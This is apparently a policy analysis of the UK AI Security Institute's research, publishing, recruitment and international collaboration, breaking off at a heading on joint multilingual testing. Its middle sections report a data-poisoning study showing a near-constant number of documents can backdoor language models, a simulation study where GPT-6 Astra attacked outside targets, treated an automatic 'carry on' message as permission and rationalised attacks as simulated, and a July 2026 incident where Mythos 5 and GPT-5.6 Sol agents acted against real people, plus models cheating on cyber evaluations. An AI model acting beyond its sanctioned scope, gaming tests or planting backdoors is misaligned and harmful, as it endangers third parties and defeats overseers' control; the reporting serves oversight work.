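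A well-funded group of universities could probably have done the persuasion study, since it required no secret knowledge or unreleased models. Critics who think the institute does work that academics could do can therefore fairly cite it as an example. But half of its authors were outside academics, so the study also gave the institute's staff the contact with specialists that supporters of publishing hope for.

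### A preprint with a company whose models the institute tests

Developers train models on text from the web, so an attacker could publish documents there that teach a model a hidden behaviour, or backdoor. The behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Security researchers call this attack data poisoning.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. If that share were 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 12 billion tokens would take 12 million tokens of planted text, and poisoning one trained on 260 billion would take 260 million. On that assumption, larger models would be safer because they are trained on more text.

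In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker could poison the models they studied with a small, roughly constant number of documents, however much clean text the models were also trained on. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models were about as vulnerable as the smallest, despite training on more than 20 times as much clean text. Smaller experiments on existing models showed the same pattern, including at the later stage when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

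The main experiments used a harmless backdoor that made the model produce nonsense. A more dangerous behaviour might be harder to plant, and further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors. Frontier models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. The study is therefore good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but weaker evidence about how easily someone could poison frontier models.

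The general finding was probably worth publishing, even though it could encourage attackers by telling them that the task is easier than they thought. Developers are best placed to fix the problem, and those who believed the old assumption had less reason to work on defences.

Six of the 13 authors were from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, four were from UK AISI and three were from Anthropic. At least one developer therefore knew the results first-hand, but this does not show that Anthropic changed how it trains its models.

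Anthropic is also one of the companies whose models UK AISI tests, so the arrangement could threaten the institute's independence. The risk was small in this case because the researchers were studying how training works in general, not evaluating Claude, and because the finding was unwelcome for every developer that trains on public text, including Anthropic. A joint paper on whether Claude is safe would be much harder to trust.

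A subtler risk is that shared projects affect which subjects the institute studies. A company can decline to join research that might embarrass it, and the institute's staff may come to prefer projects that companies will join. Personal ties matter as well. Three of UK AISI's four authors, Alexandra Souly, Xander Davies and Robert Kirk, worked closely with a rival of OpenAI and a year later also wrote the institute's report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

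Ten months after the preprint, the institute publicly named Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the model behind most of the unsanctioned actions in its July 2026 testing incident. This is fairly reassuring, because an institute protecting its co-author could have left the model unnamed.

### Testing GPT-6 Astra in a simulation

After that incident, the institute wanted to know whether newer models would also act outside their assigned task. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult hacking exercises with a stated target and measured how often they attacked someone else. The exercises involved no real systems, because the team used a version of Anthropic's Petri in which language models simulated the result of every command the agent ran.

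An AI model wrote 100 scenarios from the team's instructions, and the team ran each five times. Most scenarios began with notes about earlier failed attempts, and the agent appeared to have internet access by accident. The team switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage, trying to deliver malicious code to an outside project, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, although the team tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike, so 500 runs provide less evidence than 500 separate scenarios would. But even if each scenario counts only once, the 23-point gap between the two newer models has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

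The percentages do not predict how often the model would do this in ordinary use, because the team had asked for scenarios likely to produce the behaviour. Clearer instructions made the behaviour much less common. In the ten scenarios where GPT-6 Astra had behaved worst in early tests, it reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. After the team added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it reached that stage in 4 of 49. Any evaluator can easily add the same sentence, but 8% is still a high rate for an agent that people may run thousands of times.

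In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The only possible reply was an automatic message telling it to carry on and use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. The message is the default in one of Inspect's standard agents, so many other evaluators may be sending it too.

The main weakness of the study is that GPT-6 Astra may have known it was in a simulation. If an agent thinks its target is imaginary, an attack shows much less about what it would do to a real one. The model often discussed the possibility of a simulation in its written reasoning, apparently more than older models did, and sometimes gave it as a reason to go ahead. Souly and colleagues accepted that this might explain part of the increase between models. The problem had also affected their earlier tests, and they had since made the simulation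 more realistic.

Souly and colleagues gave several reasons to worry anyway. The model sometimes attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Some of the mistakes it claimed to find in the simulation did not exist. In one case, it treated a 64-character code as fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Its talk of simulation may therefore have been an excuse. The researchers also pointed out that the model broke its instructions whether or not the target was real. However, breaking the rules of a simulated exercise is less alarming than being willing to harm real people.

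It is also unclear whether the choice of simulator affected the results. Claude Opus 5, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, ran most of the simulations. The team used automatic checks and human readers to confirm that the prompts had not encouraged bad behaviour, but repeating some runs with another company's model as the simulator would be a stronger check. Outsiders would find this hard to do because the team printed only five of the 100 scenarios, used an internal version of Petri, and had access to the model without its safeguards.

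UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* as a technical report on 28 September 2026 and also released it as a preprint. All five authors were institute staff or affiliates, and none worked for OpenAI. According to the paper, the testing took place before the model's public release. OpenAI used results from an early version in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. This is much clearer evidence of use than exists for the persuasion study, but it is unclear whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

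### The institute's report on its own failure

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) came out on 4 August, a week after the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It ran seven models 122 times in total, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

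The institute counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do this again, because most of the actions belonged to one connected series and the runs were not independent.

Staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but the institute admitted that in several cases only the caution of outsiders had prevented a worse result.

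The institute was responsible for much of what went wrong. It wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. The agents did not break out of their sandbox. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and in some of them, errors in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete within the rules. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted in its account of the 35-page technical report that the institute had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The institute conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

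The institute had some warning. In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But on 21 July 2026, four days before the first unsanctioned action, UK AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than acting against strangers, and four days is little time to redesign a test. Still, the institute had not updated its procedures to reflect what its researchers knew about how models misbehave, so publishing research may keep staff informed without making the organisation act on what they know.

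#### What disclosure gained

Some of the benefits did not depend on publication. The institute could have privately warned the people affected, shared its records with the developers and fixed its systems. Anthropic said it planned to assess the Mythos 5 transcripts itself, which it could have done without a public report.

Publication was more useful to other evaluators. According to the institute, evaluators commonly tested models with open internet access and without safeguards, so others were probably running the same risk. The GPT-6 Astra study, partly inspired by the incident, gave them a way to look for the same behaviour without touching real systems. On 23 October the institute also published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

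The report also publicly committed the institute to three changes, so that outsiders could ask whether it had made them. But the institute's own security team, rather than outsiders, had found the mistake.

The effect on the institute's reputation is harder to judge. An organisation that reports other people's failures is more believable if it also reports its own. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents, so the institute was not the first to take the risk, and silence would have looked bad if the story had come out later. Its careful caveats also risked being overshadowed by headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Out-Law reported that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new models.

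#### What the repair cost

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before restarting them, it promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and tests designed on the assumption that an agent might go beyond its task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, reports that the institute had made these changes and could resume most evaluation work.

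Several of the institute's teams worked on the repair, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, but the institute did not say how much time they spent. If ten of its 100 or so technical staff had done nothing else for nine weeks, the repair would have taken 90 person-weeks. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

The institute published one blog post between the incident report and 28 September 2026, compared with at least four in the same weeks of 2025. Security work may have taken researchers away from their papers, though the numbers are small and a quiet summer could explain part of the difference.

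Most of this burden came from the failure, since the institute would have had to secure its systems whether or not it published. Publishing the reports added staff time for writing them and answering questions, which was probably small in comparison.

The repair may also need more work. Live monitoring was one of the three changes UK AISI promised, and on 23 November the institute published a case study of how one part of an evaluation can undermine claims that monitors are reliable. But the hardest tests have restarted. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a new cyber range that the institute called its hardest so far, and both models solved it.

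The incident has also influenced the institute's advice. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) draws on three years of testing to recommend practices for developers, and notes that risks now appear while companies are still developing a model. The paper was part of the government's plan for shared principles and standards, but the institute said it was not trying to impose requirements.

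### A year of output

The institute's blog lists 33 posts for 2025. Sorting each one by its main subject, using only the title and one-sentence summary, gives these totals:

| Type of post | Number |
|---|---|
| Research findings and methods | 18 |
| Plans, partnerships, grants and other news | 10 |
| Tests of named models, joint tests with other countries, and trends | 3 |
| New software | 2 |

Some posts could fit in two rows. For example, the statistical framework HiBayES counts here as a method but is also a tool. One post may also introduce several papers, and some papers may have no post.

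The blog does not indicate which work has passed peer review. Only the post on persuasion names a journal. Another post previews the institute's research at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that reviews papers before accepting them, but its summary does not give the number of papers. At least one of the year's studies was therefore peer-reviewed, and probably several more were, but the percentage can't be calculated from the blog.

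The pace has since increased, with 41 posts in 2026 by 26 October, which shows that publishing is a regular part of the institute's work. Many of the papers describe tests or ways to improve them, so the increase does not show that research is crowding out testing.

### What the institute withholds

The institute leaves out details that could help an attacker even when it publishes the main result, as it did with most of the GPT-6 Astra scenarios. It also protects people who did nothing wrong. Its incident report did not name the software project or the individuals that the agents had targeted.

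The institute is more open about its research on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues released their code and the materials needed to replicate the study, although they had shown how to make a small model much more persuasive. The difference is defensible because a persuasive chatbot is less dangerous than a biological weapon and the study's training methods were already widely known, though it is harder to defend now that AI can out-argue champion debaters.

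Other details belong to the companies. UK AISI sometimes sees a model before release and can have the model's safeguards switched off. In the GPT-6 Astra study, it could read all of the model's written reasoning, but the study included only short extracts that the researchers chose. A developer that grants access voluntarily would probably stop if the institute revealed the developer's trade secrets or told rivals about an unannounced model.

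The institute also has to protect its test methods and national security information. These are good reasons for secrecy, but readers cannot tell whether a result was withheld because it was dangerous or embarrassing.

By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, but only three of its blog posts were mainly about tests of models that it named. Other results went into developers' system cards or into reports that covered many models at once. The institute was more open in 2026, publishing five such posts by late October on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers. Google's Gemini did not appear in any title or summary, although the institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. There may be an innocent explanation, such as results that appeared in broader studies, but gaps like this make people suspicious.

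The institute could reduce the suspicion by listing every model it tests, with a delay for unreleased ones, and giving a general reason whenever it withholds a result. It could also let a trusted outsider see the confidential records. In August it said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. A reviewer with full access could confirm that the published account was fair without revealing anything dangerous.

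## Recruiting and keeping researchers at the British institute

UK AISI hires from the same small group of researchers as the companies whose models it tests, and those companies pay far more. The institute has still grown quickly, so something about the job clearly appeals to people. It is hard to tell whether that is the chance to publish, because most of the evidence for any single attraction is indirect.

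### Staff and pay

The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), a progress report by the institute's chair. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and about 200 people in all, according to *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's advert for a new head. That is a net gain of at least 77 technical staff in 28 months, so the institute must have hired nearly three a month even if nobody left.

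The institute's researchers came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. Others joined early in their careers, including Xander Davies, who leads a team that tries to break models' safeguards and who came after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

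Most of the institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advert for its Model Transparency team with a deadline in June 2026, gives the full scale:

| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 |
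| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £71,525 | £73,475 |

The institute expected to fill this job at Level 4, or possibly Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. It also pays a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary only, worth about £12,800 at Level 4.

The allowance makes these salaries possible, and at Level 7 it is more than half of the total. However, it doesn't seem to protect researchers from inflation. An advert from earlier in 2026 for the Misuse Red Team, also titled *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, had the same totals with lower base salaries and higher allowances. Between the two adverts, the Level 7 base rose by £2,755, or 4%, and the allowance fell by the same amount, so a researcher at that level gained only a slightly better pension.

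Anthropic advertised a London job in alignment research, which overlaps with the institute's work, at £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares. By about May 2026 the range had risen to £260,000 to £370,000, according to a later copy of the advert, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The new minimum is 2.7 times the top of Level 4 and 1.8 times the institute's highest advertised research salary.

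Shares in AI companies widen the pay gap. The New York Times reported in May that Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, up from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023. It also reported that many of the institute's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to do what some called a government "tour of duty". The phrase suggests public service, but also that they do not expect to stay permanently.

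### Faster hiring and temporary contracts

British government departments normally have to fill jobs through fair and open competition, which the Civil Service Commission regulates. This was too slow for AI researchers, who are used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the institute asked for help in 2024 and what the Commission agreed to.

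The law lets the Commission exempt some appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. Departments usually request approval for each senior appointment separately. For the institute, the Commission piloted "Class Approvals", which set conditions for a type of job in advance and let the institute choose the people. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report whom it appointed. The Commission was satisfied enough to expand the pilot and then offer the same arrangement to other organisations.

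The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen of these appointments. It covers about six months and only the better-paid or more senior jobs. Roughly half of the fifteen were research jobs. The others were for software engineers, managers and specialists such as a chief information security officer, whose careers probably depend less on publishing papers.

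All 15 appointments were temporary, for 24 months. This makes any figure for turnover (the share of staff who leave in a year) hard to interpret. If 40 of 100 staff had two-year contracts, about 20 contracts would end each year. If the institute renewed half of them, turnover would be 10% even if nobody resigned. Permission to publish might persuade some people to accept a renewal, but only if the institute offers them one.

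### Papers as a qualification

In its Red Team advert, the AI Security Institute asked for a record of peer-reviewed papers at leading machine-learning conferences or journals. Its Model Transparency advert was less strict, accepting technical publications, blog posts and other public work. In its *Chief Research Officer* advert, the institute sought a scientific leader with "a significant body of research work in frontier AI" who could attract other researchers.

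The institute uses papers to decide whom to hire. Interviewers can read a candidate's paper and see how other researchers responded to it, which is harder with confidential company work. People who have published a lot also tend to want to continue, so it would be awkward to hire them for their papers and then tell them to stop. But this is an inference about what they want, because hiring people for their papers doesn't show that they join to publish, just as requiring a degree doesn't show that they join to study.

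Both adverts for researchers promise "Opportunities to publish and collaborate externally", along with early access to models, plenty of computing power, money for conferences and freedom from pressure to make products. Neither suggests that publishing is the main attraction.

The open-source software also helps with recruitment. Both adverts give Inspect as an example of testing software that applicants might know. Anyone can download it, so a student or company engineer can learn to use the institute's main tool before applying. This saves training time, even for recruits with no interest in writing papers.

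### What scientists give up to publish

Economists have tried to put a price on the freedom to publish. The best-known attempt is *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by Scott Stern. This price is hard to estimate by comparing the salaries of scientists who publish with those of scientists who don't, because the most able people may get both more money and more freedom.

For example, an outstanding biologist might be able to earn £100,000 in a job without publishing or £80,000 in a job with it, while a good one could earn £70,000 or £56,000. If the outstanding biologist takes the job with publishing and the good one takes the job without it, the one who publishes earns £10,000 more. A salary survey would suggest that publishing raises pay, although either biologist would earn 20% less by choosing the job with publishing.

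Stern avoided this problem by comparing several job offers to the same person. The survey covered biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre. They reported the salary in each offer, whether the employer allowed or encouraged publication, and whether they could continue their existing research.

The main sample was small, with 164 offers to 66 people (Williams, *Scientific workforce*, MIT lecture notes, 2015). When Stern ignored who had received each offer, the jobs with more scientific freedom seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could have been due to chance. Among offers to the same person, however, those jobs paid about 20% less (−0.19 on a logarithmic scale, which converts to 17%). The pattern held when Stern left out university jobs. In an earlier version, a 1999 working paper, Stern estimated the discount at 25%.

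Publishing can affect pay in two ways. Scientists may accept less money because they enjoy publishing, or because it will help their careers. But it may also make them more productive, in which case they can bargain for some of the gain. In the model that Williams sets out, the difference in pay between a job with scientific freedom and one without it is

γ(φβ − α)

where γ is the scientist's ability, β is how much more valuable the freedom makes the scientist's work, φ is the share of that gain the scientist obtains, and α is how much the scientist values the freedom. The job pays less when α is larger than φβ. The 20% is therefore a net figure, and scientists may value the freedom at more than 20% of their pay if it also makes them more productive.

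Even so, a discount of this size cannot explain why people work at UK AISI. Taking 20% off Anthropic's lowest advertised salary of £260,000 leaves £208,000, still more than twice the top of Level 4. The discount would account for less than a third of the pay gap between the two jobs. It may account for even less, because researchers could also publish at Anthropic, where the job includes contributing to research papers, blog posts and talks.

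Research freedom at the institute may still differ from that at a company. An institute researcher can compare models from several companies and publish results that embarrass one of them, work that a company would be unlikely to fund. Someone who wants to write that kind of paper has a good reason to work for the government, but part of the attraction is then the institute's independence and its access to many companies' models.

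Stern's estimate is also an average. In *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked doctoral students how much extra pay they would need to accept an industrial job that did not let them publish. The answers varied widely, and some students would have given up publishing for little or nothing. A ban on papers at UK AISI would probably drive away some researchers and hardly bother others. The ban would matter more if the best researchers were among those it drove away, as Stern assumes in his model but does not prove.

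Williams points out that scientists may accept the discount in pay because a good list of papers will get them a better job later, rather than because they love science. This possibility matters for an institute with many two-year contracts. Publishing could help it recruit researchers, but could also help them leave, because companies that want to hire them can read their papers.

Letting researchers choose their own projects may also save money. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein (2008) in which scientists accept lower pay in return for control over their work, but sometimes use that control to work on things that interest them and have little practical value. Freedom is most worthwhile in early research, when nobody knows what will succeed. Close to a finished product, the employer gains more by telling people what to do. By the same reasoning,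 freedom at UK AISI makes much more sense for someone looking for new ways to detect deception than for someone checking a model that a company plans to release next week.

### Doing research to understand research

The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave a different reason for an organisation to do its own research. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they defined the title term as the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This ability depends on what people already know, so a company's research prepares its staff to follow other people's discoveries, in addition to producing any of its own. In the working paper, Stern called this sort of participation in science a "ticket of admission".

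The idea fits UK AISI well because companies do much of the research that the institute has to understand. According to the Model Transparency advert, staff may review developers' risk assessments and arguments for a model's safety before release. Someone who has tried to train a model to hide its abilities is better placed to notice when a developer's test for hidden abilities is weak. Cohen and Levinthal also argued that an organisation's ability to understand outside research builds on itself, so one that stops investing in a fast-moving field may later fail to see what it has missed.

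This is a stronger argument for research than for publication. The New York Times reported that the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so its staff must be learning a lot without publishing. But outside researchers have little reason to join a project they can never talk about.

The institute was too slow to put its knowledge to use before its July 2026 testing incident, but it has done better at teaching other officials. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at the institute, and a colleague developed training on advanced AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

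Researchers also take this kind of knowledge with them when they leave. If experienced researchers stay for only two years, the institute has to keep rebuilding that knowledge, and old papers are only a partial substitute.

### Stress, slow hiring and departures

The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several of the institute's employees had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of mental-health difficulties. According to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), a Korean newspaper account (이, 2026), four people familiar with the matter linked this to intense testing before new models came out. They also mentioned how fast the technology was spreading and improving.

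These second-hand descriptions of a few people are poor evidence of how common the problem is. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the researchers' schedule depends on company release dates that they cannot change. The institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April.

The report is evidence against the idea that interesting research is enough to keep people, but it provides less evidence about the effect of publishing. Time for a long project might be a relief from one urgent test after another, but a paper could also become extra work in the evening. To find out which is more common, the institute could compare stress and sick leave among people who do mostly testing, mostly research, or both.

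The institute also faces hiring problems that publishing papers cannot solve. Wallich said that rigid promotion rules frustrate civil servants, and that slow, restrictive security clearance can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in secret settings. Standard interview panels and hiding applicants' names can make rare technical skills harder to spot. The institute considers applicants of any nationality but strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. Class Approvals shorten the process but do not remove these obstacles.

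The AI Security Institute had eight listings on its jobs page in October 2026. Four were open invitations to express interest, including one for research director. That is not many for an organisation of 200 people, although one open invitation can lead to several hires. It looks more like a constant search for rare specialists than an attempt to replace a large part of the staff.

The two departures that are easiest to trace were to nonprofits rather than AI companies, which shows that people don't always leave the institute for money. Wallich moved to the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit, and Allaire, the creator of Inspect, founded another, Meridian Labs. Other researchers may well have left for companies without any announcement, so these two examples are little evidence of the overall pattern.

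The institute's leadership has also changed. Ilott was director in 2024, Adam Beaumont was interim director by May 2026, and de Zoete and Burnikell were signing letters as directors by the end of November. Frequent changes of leader can unsettle researchers, but leaders themselves rarely leave over permission to publish.

### How much retention would have to improve

UK AISI does not seem to publish its staff turnover, so outsiders cannot calculate whether research helps it keep enough staff to justify the resources spent on it. An invented example can show what the answer depends on.

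Suppose an institute has 100 staff who spend a fifth of their time on research, which takes 20 staff-years of work every year. If 30% of staff would leave each year without the research but only 15% leave with it, the research prevents 15 departures a year. If each departure uses up 0.75 staff-years in recruitment, vacancies and training, preventing them saves 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 staff-years. To justify the time spent on it, the research itself must be worth the other 8.75 staff-years, or at least 44% as much per hour as the testing or advice it replaced.

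Halving turnover is a very large effect for one feature of a job. The table changes only that assumption:

| Turnover with research | Departures prevented | Staff-years returned | Staff-years the research must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 11.25 | 8.75 |
| 20% | 10 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 3.75 | 16.25 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 35% | 5 more | 3.75 lost | 23.75 |

The last row covers the possibility that papers make staff easier for other employers to find. Even in the first row, better retention leaves a large cost uncovered. To cover all of it, the institute would have to prevent about 27 departures a year, cutting turnover from 30% to about 3%, which is hard to believe in a field where companies pay several times as much. Unless replacing people is much more expensive than this, an institute needs its research to be useful, with better retention as an added benefit.

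The example overstates the staff time needed for publishing, because it counts all of the research time. If the institute would do the research anyway, publishing adds only the time for writing, security checks and replies to reviewers. Suppose that takes a quarter of the research time, or 5 staff-years. Preventing seven departures would then save more staff time than publishing takes. So a modest effect on retention could justify publishing research that the institute already has good reasons to do, but would not justify starting a research programme just to keep staff happy.

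### Separating publishing from the rest of the job

The institute's staff get the mission, the access, the computing power, the supplement and the chance to publish at the same time, so any of these benefits could explain the growth from 23 technical staff to more than 100.

The institute's mission has the most direct support as a reason researchers join. Hogarth told The New York Times that government had a role in getting the technology right, and after joining he sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Wallich said the institute had shown that mission can attract technical experts. But neither is a neutral source, because people like to give public-spirited reasons for their choices and Hogarth chairs the institute.

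Early access to AI models is another strong possible explanation for why researchers join or stay, because few other employers can offer it. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing in April 2026. The institute says it can also draw on public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, though a researcher at a big AI company would have plenty of computing power too. Without the supplement, it is hard to imagine many senior researchers accepting £71,525, when even £145,000 is far below what companies pay.

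Different explanations predict different patterns:

| Main attraction | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Publishing | People leave more often when managers block or delay their papers |
| Mission | People on secret projects stay as long as those who publish |
| Access to unreleased models | People leave when a company restricts access or their work no longer needs it |
| Computing power | Offers from universities are easier to beat than offers from companies |
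| Pay supplement | Departures rise as the gap with company pay grows |

Comparing the institute's own teams would be a good first test of whether publishing helps keep researchers, because the teams share a salary scale and broad mission. The institute's published research agenda leaves out the details of its work on chemistry and biology, while its alignment researchers can be much more open. If both groups stay equally long, publishing probably has little effect on retention. The comparison is imperfect, since alignment researchers are likely to have better offers from AI companies than biologists. Following the same people over time would also help, by showing whether they become more likely to leave after a manager refuses permission for a paper.

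The institute could copy Stern's method by asking everyone who receives a job offer, including those who turn it down, what other offers they have and what each includes. At its recent rate of growth, the institute adds about 33 technical staff a year, so a few years of records could match Stern's sample of 66 people, even if many recruits had only one offer. The answers would be most useful when the rival jobs differed, for example when one company let researchers publish papers and another didn't.

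The institute could also use Sauermann and Roach's approach and ask staff to choose between hypothetical jobs. One job might pay £20,000 more but forbid publication, with everything else the same. This would separate the appeal of pay from the appeal of publishing, but staff give up nothing when they turn down hypothetical money. Real resignations are better evidence, provided that the institute counts expired contracts separately and records where people go. A turnover rate doesn't distinguish a researcher who leaves for a university to publish more from one who leaves for a company to triple their salary.

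## Shared tools and joint tests in Singapore, Japan and the international network

Few countries can match UK AISI's budget or its 100 technical staff. Shared software should help smaller institutes most, because a testing framework takes roughly the same work to maintain however many people use it. If that work needs two engineers, they are 2% of UK AISI's technical staff but 20% at an institute with ten. Singapore and Japan have nevertheless each released their own tool.

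### Singapore's toolkit for companies

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched Project Moonshot in May 2024. Moonshot is an open-source toolkit for testing language models and the applications that companies build on them. It can put a fixed set of questions to an application and score the answers, or generate hostile prompts to look for weaknesses. Users can run it from a web page or a command line. According to the launch announcement on Kyodo News PR Wire, even people without technical training should be able to understand the results.

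The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up in 2023, now develops the toolkit. The foundation has more than 200 members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. It also accredits testing firms and runs a programme that connects them with companies that use AI.

Many of Moonshot's tests follow IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines that cover five risks: invented facts, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to override an application's safeguards. Testers first check what the whole application produces, then examine its parts if the results are poor.

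A bank might build a customer-service chatbot on a commercial model and find that it invents refund rules. The fault may lie in the component that looks up the bank's documents, and a better model would not fix that. To check a loan adviser for bias, the bank could submit the same application twice with different names and see whether the recommendation changes. The bank also has to choose its own pass mark. IMDA rejected a universal one because some applications, such as medical diagnosis, need to be more accurate than others, such as answering general enquiries.

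UK AISI mostly studies security risks, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Singapore's tests cover concerns of businesses such as banks, including refund rules and local law. These tests are much easier to publish because questions about refunds or local law are no use to an attacker.

There is little evidence that companies use AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot* (2023). In February 2026, its code page had 308 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and the software was still labelled beta. More than 30 companies had joined a testing pilot and more than 60 had commented on the draft guidelines, but neither required installing the toolkit. The clearest user is Singapore's AI safety institute, which used it to run part of an international test.

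### Japan's guides and test tool

Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) published a guide to evaluating AI safety and another to red-teaming before it released any software. The evaluation guide is for people who develop or provide AI systems, and covers what to test, who should do it and when. Japan AISI drew on two American documents from NIST, a Singaporean catalogue of evaluation methods and Japan's own guidelines for business to write it.

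In September 2025 the institute released the AI Safety Evaluation Environment, an open-source tool that, according to Japan AISI (2026), puts the two guides into practice. This is some evidence against the claim that shared tools prevent duplication, because Japan had originally planned to rely on other institutes' evaluations, and both Inspect and Moonshot were already available. But a Japanese company that wants to follow Japanese guidance may well prefer a tool designed around it.

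Much of Japan's technical work on AI safety takes place outside its AI Safety Institute, which describes itself as a hub for AI safety in Japan and a source of support for the government (Japan AISI, 2025). The institute's September 2025 list of national projects includes a safety dataset and automated red-teaming at the National Institute of Informatics, and research on adversarial attacks at RIKEN, a large public research organisation (Japan AISI, 2025). A hub can operate with fewer researchers of its own, but it has less control over what outside researchers study.

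Since October 2025, several companies have helped the institute plan the tool's future through a task force that interviewed outside experts and drew up a long list of problems to consider. Japan AISI said the group would take account of feedback from users, so some people have presumably tried the tool. That does not show how many people use it, or whether it has helped any company find and fix a fault.

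### The international network

Japan and Singapore also belong to an international network of institutes that began work in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States initiated the network and was its first chair.

It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego, members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported the change on 9 December. (A presentation by Japan AISI dates it to February 2026.)

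The new name fairly describes what the members do together. They have published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced in the United States. They also run joint tests. In February 2025 they presented one in Paris on how well evaluations work in different languages, and that July they published a larger one on agents.

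### The 2025 exercise on agents

Nine of the ten members took part in the agents exercise, all except the United States. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explained that the main purpose was to improve test methods, not to rank models, and they did not name the models. The exercise had two parts, on different software:

| | Fraud and data leaks | Hacking |
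|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | UK AISI |
| Software | Moonshot | Inspect |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode |
| Models acting as agents | A (larger, closed) and B (smaller, open) | E and F (both open) |
| Attempts at each task | 1 | 10 |

#### Fraud and data leaks in nine languages

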